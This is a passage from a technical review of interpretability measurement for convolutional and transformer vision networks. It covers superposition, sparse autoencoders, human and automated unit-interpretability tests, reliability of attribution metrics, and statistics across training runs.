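Without dropout, ResNet34 has clearer units than VGG-13, but with dropout, VGG-13's are clearer. VGG-13 scores better on polysemanticity with or without dropout. Penalizing large activations during training had larger effects than dropout. It raised ResNet34's clarity from 45.0 to 60.2 and lowered its polysemanticity from 91.5 to 67.0, while VGG-13's polysemanticity hardly changed. These results are another reason to score each architecture under several training recipes and to report clarity and polysemanticity separately.

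These scores cover only a unit's strongest responses, and they depend on the pretrained model's measure of similarity. Dreyer and colleagues note that zebra and boarfish stripes may appear redundant by that measure, although a network that distinguishes the two animals uses them differently.

### More features than units

Every score so far except informativeness relies on single units being the natural parts of a layer. They may not be, because a layer can store more features than it has units, which is called *superposition*. Each feature then corresponds to a direction (a particular combination of activations), and the directions overlap.

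Suppose a layer has two units, before any ReLU, and stores three features along these directions:

$$w_1=(1,\,0),\qquad w_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad w_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

When only feature 1 is present, the activations are $(1,0)$. The next layer can check for each feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU removes the negative values, so only feature 1 remains. The same method works when only feature 2 or only feature 3 is present. If features 2 and 3 appear together, the activations are $(-1,0)$ and the dot products are −1, 0.5 and 0.5, so both features remain at half strength. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together.

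Both units in this layer respond to more than one feature, so they would score as mixed, but someone who knew the directions of the layer's three clean features could read each one. Some overlap is unavoidable because there are more features than units. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, use a lower bound on the errors this overlap causes, which is that the squared errors for $m$ unrelated features in $d$ units add up to at least $m-d$.

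Even without superposition, features can lie along directions that don't match individual units. In the rotation experiment on AlexNet, for example, only the alignment between features and units changed. A network's wiring could plausibly affect this alignment too, for instance where skip connections add two sets of units together. If so, a lower unit-by-unit score for one design may mean that its features are harder to find rather than more mixed.

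### Directions that are easier to interpret than units

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for such directions in an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged each unit's activation map over positions, so that every image became a list of 256 activations. They then used K-means clustering to group images with similar lists into 256 clusters, each of which supplied one direction. They scored every unit and every direction by the similarity of its five most activating images, measured with LPIPS, a visual similarity metric based on another network.

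The directions scored higher than the units. They also did better in a simulated psychology experiment. In it, a program is given images that strongly activate a unit or direction and picks which of two new images also strongly activates it. The advantage was largest when the program compared images by colour and smaller when it compared them by class.

Mixing units at random doesn't have this effect. When Klindt and colleagues added the activations of two units, most pairs were less interpretable than the better unit alone, though a good fraction were more interpretable. Units that were already easy to interpret gained the least.

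Two findings limit what we can conclude from this about learned features. The similarity measure predicted people's choices reasonably well only in early layers, where its agreement score reached 0.71 (0.5 is guessing), so Klindt and colleagues confined the main analysis to one early layer. They also found a gap between directions and units in untrained networks. K-means groups images that the layer represents similarly, and these may tend to look alike even when the weights are random. The gap would show that training put features into superposition only if it were larger in the trained network than in an untrained copy.

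### Superposition in convolutional networks in 2026

"Superposition" now has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with the first. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) uses "shared-scene superposition" for the overlap between what different units retain about one image. Shu traced single units from the last stage of two ResNets, a DenseNet and a ConvNeXt back to pixels, and each reconstruction showed most of the scene, including the background. When Shu added the reconstructions together using the classifier's positive and negative weights, much of the shared content cancelled and the object stood out.

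This is evidence that many units share information, but not that the layer stores more features than it has units. A pruning test also supports the idea that units share information. After Shu removed 90% of the units in ConvNeXt's last layer and trained a new linear classifier on the rest, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell only from 88.2% to 87.5%. The reconstructions are weaker evidence, because Shu trained the method's correction steps to make the combined picture resemble the original image, which may push scene content into each unit's picture.

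The units were not interchangeable, however, because a unit could carry information about the whole scene and still matter mainly for one part of it. Shu ranked the units by how much of their reconstruction fell on the tail of one Birman cat, then removed 70% of them. Across test images of the breed, the average probability of "Birman" was 0.61 when the units most focused on the tail were removed first and 0.88 when they were removed last.

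Park, Kang and colleagues studied superposition in the original sense. They trained a convolutional network on more than 100,000 microscope images of nerve cells, some healthy and some with one of three types of Parkinson's mutation. Single units responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes, which are different structures inside the cell. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to separate the two.

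### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of another network, whose weights stay fixed. It turns a layer's activations $h$ into a longer list of new features $f$, few of which are active at once, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from them. In the basic form,

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b),\qquad \hat h = W_d f,\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k f_k$$

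The penalty $\lambda$ controls how sparse the features are. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in the original layer, so one can compute clarity, polysemanticity or concept matches for the new features instead of the units. Comparisons between two networks then don't depend on whether their features line up with units.

But the result depends on the number of new features and on the penalty. Park, Kang and colleagues used a variant called a gated sparse autoencoder and obtained these results, where accuracy is that of a linear classifier (90.3% on the original activations):

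| New features | Penalty | Average number active | Variation not reconstructed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 800 | 2.7 | 73% | 88.5% |
| 8,192 | 800 | 9.8 | 30% | 89.9% |
| 4,096 | 200 | 13.2 | 24% | 89.5% |
| 4,096 | 3,200 | 2.9 | 72% | 88.2% |

For their interpretability analysis, the researchers chose the setting in the last row, whose features overlapped least. In example maps, these features isolate single structures such as the envelope of the cell nucleus. But they leave out 72% of the variation in the original activations. Most of the omitted variation seems unnecessary for telling the four classes apart, though it could matter to someone who wants to understand the whole layer. The examples were also chosen and judged by eye, so they depend on the visual inspection that the measures were meant to avoid.

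The same penalty can be weaker for one network than for another, which makes the comparison unfair. If one network's activations are ten times larger, the reconstruction error grows a hundredfold but the penalty term only tenfold, so the penalty is effectively ten times weaker. Park, Kang and colleagues avoid this by scaling each list of activations to the same length. One can then vary the penalty for each network and compare their scores at equal reconstruction error, repeating this with several numbers of new features and several seeds. As with inactive units, averages should leave out features that never become active. More than half of the 8,192 features in the table never did.

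It also helps to put the reconstructed activations back into the network and measure its accuracy. A large drop means the autoencoder has missed something the network uses. The method also matters, since K-means directions scored higher than sparse autoencoder directions in Klindt and colleagues' experiment.

After these checks, researchers can interpret the scores for units and for new features together. If a lateral network scores worse than a plain one on individual units but equally well on the new features, the lateral connections have probably changed how features line up with units. If it scores worse on both, its features are probably harder to separate, at least with that kind of autoencoder.

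## Check the measures against human performance

The clarity and polysemanticity scores agreed with crowdworkers' judgements of image crops. But people can find a unit's crops coherent without knowing what else activates it. Having people predict the unit's response to a new image is a stricter test.

### The two-choice experiment

In each trial, a participant sees nine images on the right of the screen that strongly activate a unit and nine on the left that activate it least. Two new images appear in the middle, one from each end of the unit's activation range. The participant picks the one that goes with the images on the right. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 50%. For convolutional layers, a unit's activation here means its activation map averaged over all positions.

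Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran this experiment on nine networks. Six were GoogLeNet, DenseNet-201, ResNet-50, a wider ResNet-50, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt, and a vision transformer. The other three were a ResNet-50 and a transformer, both trained with CLIP's method, and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 responses on 767 randomly chosen units, and 76,000 of the responses passed the quality checks.

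When the reference images were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Few of the differences between networks were statistically significant, and people did slightly worse on ConvNeXt and the transformers than on GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. Synthetic reference images, which an algorithm generates to activate the unit as strongly as possible, helped people less than photographs did.

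The lack of significant differences doesn't show that the networks are equally interpretable. Zimmermann and colleagues planned the experiment to detect a gap of ten percentage points, the smallest they considered relevant in practice. If scores vary between units with a standard deviation of 15 points, as they assumed, detecting a gap of three points would take about 390 units per network (with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real gap), but they tested only 84. Two matched networks that differ only in a few lateral connections could easily be less than ten points apart.

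The 80% figure also depends on using extreme test images. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the experiment with test images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of each unit's activations, and did the same at the low end, while keeping the reference images as extreme as before. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic reference images it fell almost to chance level. Units that people understood well in the easy version were not reliably easy to understand in the harder ones.

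### Tidy maps and human scores

Zimmermann and colleagues also used these scores to test two ideas behind the preference for tidy heatmaps. The first is that a unit is easier to understand if its activation stands out at one place in the image. Within individual convolutional networks, the correlation between the human scores and the average local contrast of the units' activation maps ranged from −0.24 to 0.14. The second is that sparse units are easier to understand. They measured sparseness as the share of inactive positions and as the share of images on which the whole map is inactive, and neither was strongly related to the human scores.

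Noisy human scores don't explain these results, because the automated score described below predicts the same data well. But with about 84 units per network, correlations of up to 0.2 often arise by chance, so a weak relationship remains possible.

A small bright spot on a dark activation map is therefore poor evidence that a person could work out what the unit detects. The share of inactive positions is nearly the same statistic as the number of zeros Park and colleagues counted in their lateral network, so the increase in zeros is also poor evidence that the units became easier to understand.

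These correlations compare units within a network, and sparsity may be more informative between networks. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested features that sparse autoencoders had found in six vision transformers. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it responded, plus a synthetic image. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph, and others described the feature in words. Across the six networks, the average Hoyer sparseness of the heatmaps had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the click scores and 0.99 with how well the descriptions fitted the images.

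The results may differ partly because these participants saw the heatmaps, and a concentrated heatmap shows more precisely where to look. In the 2023 experiment, people saw only whole images. The newer study also measured sparseness on the strongest images rather than the entire validation set. Its correlations come from only six networks, none of them convolutional, and Colin and colleagues note that sparseness may vary with other properties.

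The same study gives a reason to distrust people's sense that they understand a heatmap. Participants were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5. Yet DINOv2 had the lowest click score of the six networks, and participants agreed least about what its features represented.

### The Machine Interpretability Score

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the human participants with a program in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). The program uses DreamSim, a model that rates how similar two images look and was tuned to match human ratings. The simulated experiment by Klindt and colleagues was a precursor to this method.

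Let $E^+$ be the nine images that strongly activate the unit and $E^-$ the nine that activate it least. The two test images are $q^+$ and $q^-$, and $f$ is DreamSim's similarity. The calculation has four steps:

1. Average the similarity between a test image and each set of $K=9$ reference images.
2. Subtract to find out how much more the test image resembles the strongly activating set.
3. Compare the two test images and turn the difference into a probability of choosing correctly.
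4. Average the probability over $N=20$ trials with different images.

$$s(q,E)=\frac1K\sum_{e\in E}f(q,e),\qquad \Delta(q)=s(q,E^+)-s(q,E^-)$$

$$p=\sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)]\big),\qquad \mathrm{MIS}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i$$

The function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\alpha$ sets how confident the program is. The researchers chose 0.16 for it, using 5% of the units with human scores. The 0.16 is probably a divisor, which is worth checking before implementing the formula. DreamSim's similarities are cosines, so the difference in square brackets can't exceed 4, and multiplying it by 0.16 would limit the score to 0.65, but the published scores reach 0.99.

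Suppose the strongly activating test image has an average similarity of 0.60 to $E^+$ and 0.30 to $E^-$, while the other test image has 0.35 and 0.45. Then $\Delta(q^+)=0.30$ and $\Delta(q^-)=-0.10$. Their difference is 0.40, and dividing by 0.16 gives 2.5, so $p=\sigma(2.5)\approx0.92$.

Now suppose the unit responds to three unrelated things, so only three of the nine images in $E^+$ resemble $q^+$. If those three have a similarity of 0.60 to $q^+$ and the other six 0.30, the average falls to 0.40. With everything else unchanged, $p$ drops to $\sigma(1.25)\approx0.78$. Units that respond to several unrelated things therefore tend to score lower, although the program never identifies what those things are.

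### How well the score predicts people

The Machine Interpretability Score correlates with human scores at 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across units. The figure for networks is probably somewhat too high. It covers 14 experimental conditions, apparently because the harder versions of the task count separately for two of the nine networks. Difficulty affects human scores much more than the choice of network does, so part of the 0.98 may come from the measure distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones.

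The correlation for individual units is close to the highest possible, given the noise in the human scores. With 30 responses, the score of a unit that people understand 80% of the time has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that this noise limits the correlation to about 0.82. Two older similarity models, LPIPS and DISTS, did about as well as DreamSim in comparing networks but worse on individual units.

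The researchers also made predictions before collecting new human data. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in each network, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The high group's scores averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the low group's averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. The results from 236 new participants came close to these averages, and the scores correlated with the human results at 0.85 across the new units. This is stronger evidence than a fit to existing data, though units from opposite ends of the range are the easiest to tell apart.

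### What the score found in 835 networks

Zimmermann and colleagues then computed the score for more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which they estimate would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. The network averages ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every network, so most of the differences between networks came from the worst units. Some networks had a separate group of units scoring just above 0.5, which is close to guessing. A comparison of two designs should therefore report the lower end of the distribution as well as the average.

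More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. A ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern during training. The untrained network scored above 0.5, apparently because its random units responded to colours. The average rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then declined over the remaining 99 passes as accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that networks first learn simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replace them with more complex ones. If so, a difference in score between two designs may only mean that one has reached a later stage of training.

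Scores also varied with a layer's position in the network. On average, they started high, fell over the first fifth of the network, then rose until they dropped again in the last tenth. Among convolutional and fully connected layers, wider ones scored higher, with a correlation of 0.94 between score and relative width. But Zimmermann and colleagues first averaged the layers into five groups, which hides most of the variation between individual layers. Wider layers also tend to come later in a network, so depth may explain part of the effect. For batch normalisation layers, the correlation with width was only 0.41.

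Convolutional layers generally scored higher than batch normalisation layers. The differences were small, but scores also varied little between networks. Measuring one design after its convolutions and another after its normalisation steps could therefore produce a gap unrelated to connectivity.

### Middling activations and the elimination shortcut

Both the human task and the automated score focus on extreme activations. With 20 trials, the score uses the 200 images that activate each unit most strongly and the 200 that activate it most weakly, together about 0.03% of the 1.28 million training images in ImageNet. A high score is therefore little evidence of how the unit usually behaves. As an additional check, Zimmermann and colleagues also computed the score with test images from the 98th and 2nd percentiles. If two designs differed only at the extremes, that difference would be a weak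 basis for a claim about interpretability.

People can also answer correctly without recognising what the unit detects. If the weakly activating images all show corn, and so does one of the test images, the other test image must be the right choice. To measure this, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of each unit's activation range. Participants could learn little about the unit from these images, yet they were correct 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32.

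In the original experiment, ResNet-50 had scored about 83% and the transformer about 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, so the ranking reverses. But a network with a higher baseline has less room to improve. Dividing each gain by the distance from the baseline to 100% practically ties the networks, at 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for the transformer. The original three-point lead is therefore not good evidence for either network.

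The same shortcut can raise the Machine Interpretability Score, because the score's formula includes similarity to the weakly activating images. Researchers can measure the effect by replacing $E^+$ with middle-ranked images and recomputing the score. They should do this for each network, since the human baselines differed by more than six points.

### Single units and learned combinations

The score of a single unit can also be low because the network represents a feature in a combination of units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, ran two-choice experiments on both units and combinations in ResNet50 and VGG16. They found the combinations with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a layer's activations as sums of a smaller number of patterns without negative values. To make the elimination shortcut less useful,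 they picked weakly activating images from categories similar to those of the strongly activating ones. Participants answered correctly at these rates:

| | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Single units | 76.2% | 77.1% |
| Learned combinations | 85.1% | 81.5% |

The networks did not differ significantly on single units, but ResNet50 did better than VGG16 on combinations of units. Its combinations were also spread over more units, with an average Hoyer sparseness of 0.40 against 0.45 for VGG16. This fits the idea that networks can differ in how well their features line up with single units. Testing only single units would not have shown ResNet50's advantage.

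The result doesn't show that skip connections caused the advantage, because the two networks also differ in depth and accuracy. Different layer widths may affect the Hoyer comparison. Colin and colleagues report that their control only partly removed the shortcut.

The automated score can also be used on combinations of units. In one ResNet-50 layer, the average score was 0.854 for the original units and up to 0.922 for the features found by sparse autoencoders. In a GoogLeNet layer that already scored 0.912, sparse autoencoders brought no clear benefit.

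Averages over units or combinations don't measure how many different things a layer detects, so a layer with 100 identical dog detectors could score almost perfectly. *AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) proposes two automated tests to measure consistency and variety separately. In the first, a similarity model looks for the odd image out, which measures how consistent the images that activate a unit most strongly are. The second extends this task to a group of units and estimates how many distinct concepts they cover.

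### From recognising a feature to understanding a decision

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment that comes closer to testing cause and effect. Participants see two copies of the same photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and predict which copy activates a unit more. In this experiment, a vision transformer was harder to interpret than ResNet50 and VGG16, which did not differ significantly from each other. The task only tests predictions about the unit's activation, so a participant may know exactly what the unit detects without knowing whether the network uses it to make a decision.

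Optimising for the score could widen this gap. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that designers might produce networks that score very well but make decisions that are still hard to understand. The score is therefore better evidence about networks that were not trained to improve it.

### Human tests of attribution maps

Attribution maps need different experiments because they describe a class score rather than a unit. Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, showed 62 participants photographs of angry and happy faces with most pixels hidden. An attribution method chose which pixels to reveal, from the most important 5% up to 60%, and participants named the emotion or said they didn't know. When few pixels were visible, participants did best with Guided Backpropagation, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation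 and then plain gradients.

Biessmann and Refiano also gave the masked pictures to the network and measured how well it classified them. This automated test, which resembles an insertion test, produced no clear ranking of the three methods. They conclude that automated tests don't capture what makes an explanation useful to people.

But their human test may have measured mainly how easily people could recognise the revealed face. Guided Backpropagation tends to preserve outlines even when a network's weights are random, and outlines help people recognise a smile. The network also learned little that its maps could explain. It classified about 59% of the test faces correctly, while always answering "happy" would have been correct for 61%.

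Participants also tended to give the same wrong answer as the network more often with Guided Backpropagation. Biessmann and Refiano interpret this as people following the algorithm too readily. But the trial screen showed only the masked photograph and the answer buttons, so the same pixels may have misled both the participants and the network. Either way, a map that helps people name what is in a picture doesn't necessarily help them notice when the network is wrong.

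Newer studies use similar tasks. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people tried to name an object from the parts of a photograph that a heatmap revealed. The researchers revealed the same amount of the picture for each attribution method, so no method had the advantage of showing more. The task still tests whether the heatmap shows the object, much as a localisation score does.

In other experiments, participants give their opinions of the maps. In *AIM* (2025), people preferred the Grad-CAM maps of a modified ConvNeXt to those of the ordinary version in 70.7% of comparisons. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether a gradient map gave them enough information to understand the decision and whether they trusted it. These answers measure preference and trust, and the DINOv2 result is a reason not to treat confidence as understanding.

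A more direct test would be to have people predict the network's answer, including on photographs that it misclassifies. Some participants would see the attribution map and others only the photograph. Researchers would then compare how much the maps improve people's predictions for two matched networks. Comparing the raw share of correct predictions instead would favour the more accurate network, because people can often predict its answer just by naming the object.

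## Check reliability and analyse the comparison

A measure is *reliable* if it gives consistent results and *valid* if it captures the property it is supposed to capture. Validity requires reliability, but a reliable measure may still capture the wrong property. Testing validity directly would require knowing which pixels a network really uses, which nobody knows for ordinary photographs. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne et al., 2019) therefore tests reliability with methods from psychology. A psychologist can check a test by comparing the results that different examiners get. Similarly, the paper treats each image as an examiner and checks whether the same attribution methods rank in the same order across images.

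### Agreement across images

Suppose that a faithfulness score ranks three attribution methods as follows on three images:

| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Image 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The squared difference between two images' ranks for the same method averages 1.11. For two ranks drawn from anywhere in the table, it averages 1.5. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ expected by chance:

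$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e} = 1-\frac{1.11}{1.5}\approx 0.26$$

Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable.

Tomsett and colleagues trained one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and scored four attribution methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 test images. The highest alpha was 0.48, which came from deleting the 100 most relevant pixels in order and filling them with the dataset's average colour. Without the edge detector it fell to 0.37, so some of the agreement was only about how badly the edge detector did. A second test deletes single pixels and correlates each drop in the class score with the map's value at that pixel. Its alpha was between 0.04 and 0.18.

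An average over thousands of images can still be useful when alpha is low, and the averages in this experiment had narrow confidence intervals. But a ranking based on ten images may not hold for the next ten. Before comparing designs, one can check a measure by computing alpha with networks in place of attribution methods.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, got higher values with localisation scores. They tiled two pictures of a target class with two of other classes and computed precision, the share of positive attribution that falls on the target pictures. The table gives alpha for the ranking of eight attribution methods.

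| Tiled images | ResNet50 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| All ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Two similar breeds of mountain dog | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Reliability therefore depends on the network and the images as well as on the formula, and one should check it separately for each design.

Fresz and colleagues' results also show how a reliable score can mislead. Their sensitivity score divides the positive attribution on the target pictures by all attribution there, positive and negative. For the mountain dogs on ResNet50, sensitivity had an alpha of 0.98 across four methods, while precision had an alpha of 0.24 across the same four. The likely reason is that some methods produce hardly any negative values. Such a method gets a sensitivity near 1 wherever its positive values fall, so it ranks highly on nearly every image for reasons that have little to do with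 localisation.

### Agreement between measures

Two scores meant to measure faithfulness should be high for the same maps. The scores from Tomsett and colleagues' two tests had a correlation of only 0.00 to 0.34 across images, depending on the attribution method.

Correlations across images can reflect differences between the images as well as between the maps. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, compared insertion and deletion on ResNet-50 for eight attribution methods. With both scores oriented so that higher was better, the correlations were between −0.64 and −0.72. They conclude that the two tests reflect opposite ideas of a good explanation. But if a network is very confident about a photograph, its class probability may stay high through much of both tests, which improves the insertion score and worsens the deletion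 score whatever the map. This could account for some of the negative correlation. Subtracting the score of a random map on the same image before computing the correlation would help to separate this effect from a real disagreement between the tests.

The Pointing Game was almost unrelated to insertion, deletion and ROAD, with correlations between −0.22 and 0.09. Vandersmissen and Oramas advise against using it to evaluate explanations. The low correlations show that it can't replace a faithfulness test, but they don't rule it out as a measure of localisation, which is a different property.

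Other pairs of measures are so similar that reporting both adds little. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues computed 14 measures for nine attribution methods and three dummy maps. They compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau and called two measures potentially redundant if tau exceeded 0.9, meaning they order at least 95% of all pairs of maps the same way. On ImageNet photographs, tau between the Gini index and entropy was 0.97 for ResNet-50 and 1.0 for VGG-16. In contrast, no two faithfulness measures correlated significantly in every setting tested.

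Measures that are redundant in one setting may not be redundant in another. *DocXEval* tested models that read documents and found correlations of only 0.54 to 0.66 among three complexity measures. Gini and entropy can also diverge between two networks whose maps differ in resolution.

Two measures can disagree without either being wrong. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that the idea of faithfulness doesn't settle which altered inputs to compare, which changes in the output count in an explanation's favour, or how to combine the results. Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.90 to "dog" for a photograph of two dogs on a lawn, and one map highlights the left dog while another highlights the lawn.

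| Highlighted region | Probability with only this region | Probability with everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Left dog | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Lawn | 0.20 | 0.70 |

A test of *sufficiency* keeps only the highlighted region and favours the map that highlights the dog. A test of *comprehensiveness* removes the region and favours the map that highlights the lawn, because the second dog makes up for the loss of the first. Shanklin and colleagues show that these two measures can reverse each other's rankings, and that each can also conflict with a third measure. They conclude that researchers have to justify their choice of measure by the purpose of the explanation. Researchers comparing wirings should therefore specify whether their prediction concerns evidence that is sufficient for the class score or evidence that is necessary for it.

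### Response to dummy maps

An edge detector makes its map without using the network, so it should do badly on any test of faithfulness. But when Tomsett and colleagues deleted the least relevant pixels first, it was among the best methods. Edge maps give low values to large areas of even colour, so those areas are deleted first, and painting them in the average colour removes little information.

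Stassin and colleagues tested their faithfulness measures on a random map, an edge filter and a centred blob. No measure ranked all three poorly for every network and dataset. On ResNet-50, for example, the deletion test ranked the random map well. The choice of fill-in also changed most of the faithfulness rankings considerably. The exception was a test that deletes patches instead of single pixels. Its rankings had correlations above 0.85 across four fill-ins.

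A dummy map can get a good score without the measure being faulty. A centred blob never changes, so a measure of stability should rank it first, and a random map scores well on the weight-randomisation test for the reasons given by Binder and colleagues. One should therefore write down the expected rank of each dummy map before computing any scores. If a measure's ranks differ from the expected ones on either network, a difference between the two networks on that measure is weak evidence.

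### Training runs are the unit of analysis

Even a reliable measure can give different results for two copies of the same design. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. All ten had accuracies between 84.4% and 85.9%. They then measured how differently each layer responded to every pair of 1,000 test images. In the final layer, two copies shared only 44% of the variance in these differences on average. Training on entirely separate pictures of the same classes had about as large an effect as changing the seed.

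Heatmaps vary between runs too. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference* compared saliency maps with regions that experts had marked on chest X-rays, and the IoU varied substantially over five runs that differed only in their initial weights. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), Grad-CAM maps were mostly consistent over ten seeds. But for the top 5% of pixels, maps from DenseNet161 and EfficientNetB3 overlapped markedly less across seeds than those from other architectures. Two designs can therefore differ in how much their maps vary between runs, as well as in their average scores.

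*Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the *experimental unit* as the smallest entity to which one can independently assign a treatment. In a comparison of network designs, the treatment is the connectivity, and researchers assign it to a whole training run, so the run is the experimental unit. Each image supplies only a measurement, and measurements from the same network are not independent because they all depend on what that network learned. Treating them as independent is called *pseudoreplication*. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

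### An invented comparison

The following numbers are invented. A researcher trains a residual network and a dense network with five seeds each and matches them in accuracy and size. Each copy's score is the share of its Grad-CAM map that falls on the object (the energy share), averaged over the same 1,000 photographs.

| Design | Scores of the five copies | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
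| Residual | 0.56, 0.58, 0.57, 0.59, 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.0158 |
| Dense | 0.60, 0.58, 0.61, 0.59, 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.0158 |

The t-test divides the difference between the means by its standard error:

$$t=\frac{0.60-0.57}{\sqrt{0.0158^2/5+0.0158^2/5}}=\frac{0.03}{0.01}=3.0$$

With ten scores and two estimated means, there are 8 degrees of freedom, and $p$ is about 0.017. If the designs did not differ, a gap at least this large would occur in about 1.7% of such experiments. The test should be unpaired because the residual and dense networks have weights of different shapes, so two runs with the same seed are not a matched pair. If one design's scores vary more between runs, Welch's version of the test is safer.

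Now suppose that the researcher instead treats all 5,000 image scores per design as independent. Their standard deviation is 0.20, so

$$t=\frac{0.03}{\sqrt{0.20^2/5000+0.20^2/5000}}=\frac{0.03}{0.004}=7.5$$

and $p$ falls below one in a trillion. This certainty is false. Scoring ten times as many photographs would raise $t$ to about 24 without adding a single training run. The test with five copies per design can't be misled in this way, because extra photographs only make each copy's average more precise. It does treat the photographs as fixed, though, so one should repeat the comparison on a second set of images.

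The researcher also tested three other measures. With four tests at the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm can be nearly 19%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0125, and the localisation result no longer passes. This doesn't show that the designs are equal. If the true difference is 0.03, a comparison with five runs per design has slightly less than an even chance of passing the stricter threshold, and one with eight has about an 80% chance. The researcher has to fix the number of runs in advance, since adding runs until $p$ is small enough produces false alarms.

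Even eight runs would test only one training recipe. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) points out that varying only the seed covers a "small biased slice" of the networks that a design can produce. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) found that data sampling and the choice of training settings also markedly affect results. If the seed, data split and training settings all changed from run to run, the scores would probably spread more widely and the experiment would need more runs, but its result would apply to the design rather than to one recipe.

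### Effect sizes and conflicting results

A $p$-value alone doesn't show how large a difference is. The dense network's maps have three percentage points more of their total on the object than the residual network's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 5.3 points. This difference is large compared with the variation between runs, as the dense copy scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs of a dense and a residual copy. It is small compared with the variation between images. If the image scores are roughly normally distributed, a random score from the dense design is higher than a random score from the residual design only about 54% of the time, so someone looking at individual maps would hardly notice the difference.

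Suppose that the four measures gave these results, with higher scores better on each:

| Measure | Residual | Dense | Difference (95% interval) | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy share, Grad-CAM | 0.57 | 0.60 | +0.03 (0.007 to 0.053) | 0.017 |
| Single-deletion score, Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 0.27 | −0.04 (−0.063 to −0.017) | 0.004 |
| Clarity of units | 0.46 | 0.47 | +0.01 (−0.013 to 0.033) | 0.35 |
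| Machine Interpretability Score | 0.88 | 0.87 | −0.01 (−0.022 to 0.002) | 0.08 |

Stassin and colleagues use Holm's correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest $p$ with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The faithfulness result passes, but the localisation result fails because its $p$ of 0.0171 is above 0.05/3 (0.0167).

The table shows that the residual network's Grad-CAM maps predict the effect of deleting patches better, while the dense network's maps may lie more on the object. The units show no clear difference on either of the last two measures. The average of the four differences, −0.0025, is less useful because it would make the designs look practically the same. Any single score would need weights for how much gain in localisation makes up for a loss of faithfulness, and no experiment provides those weights.

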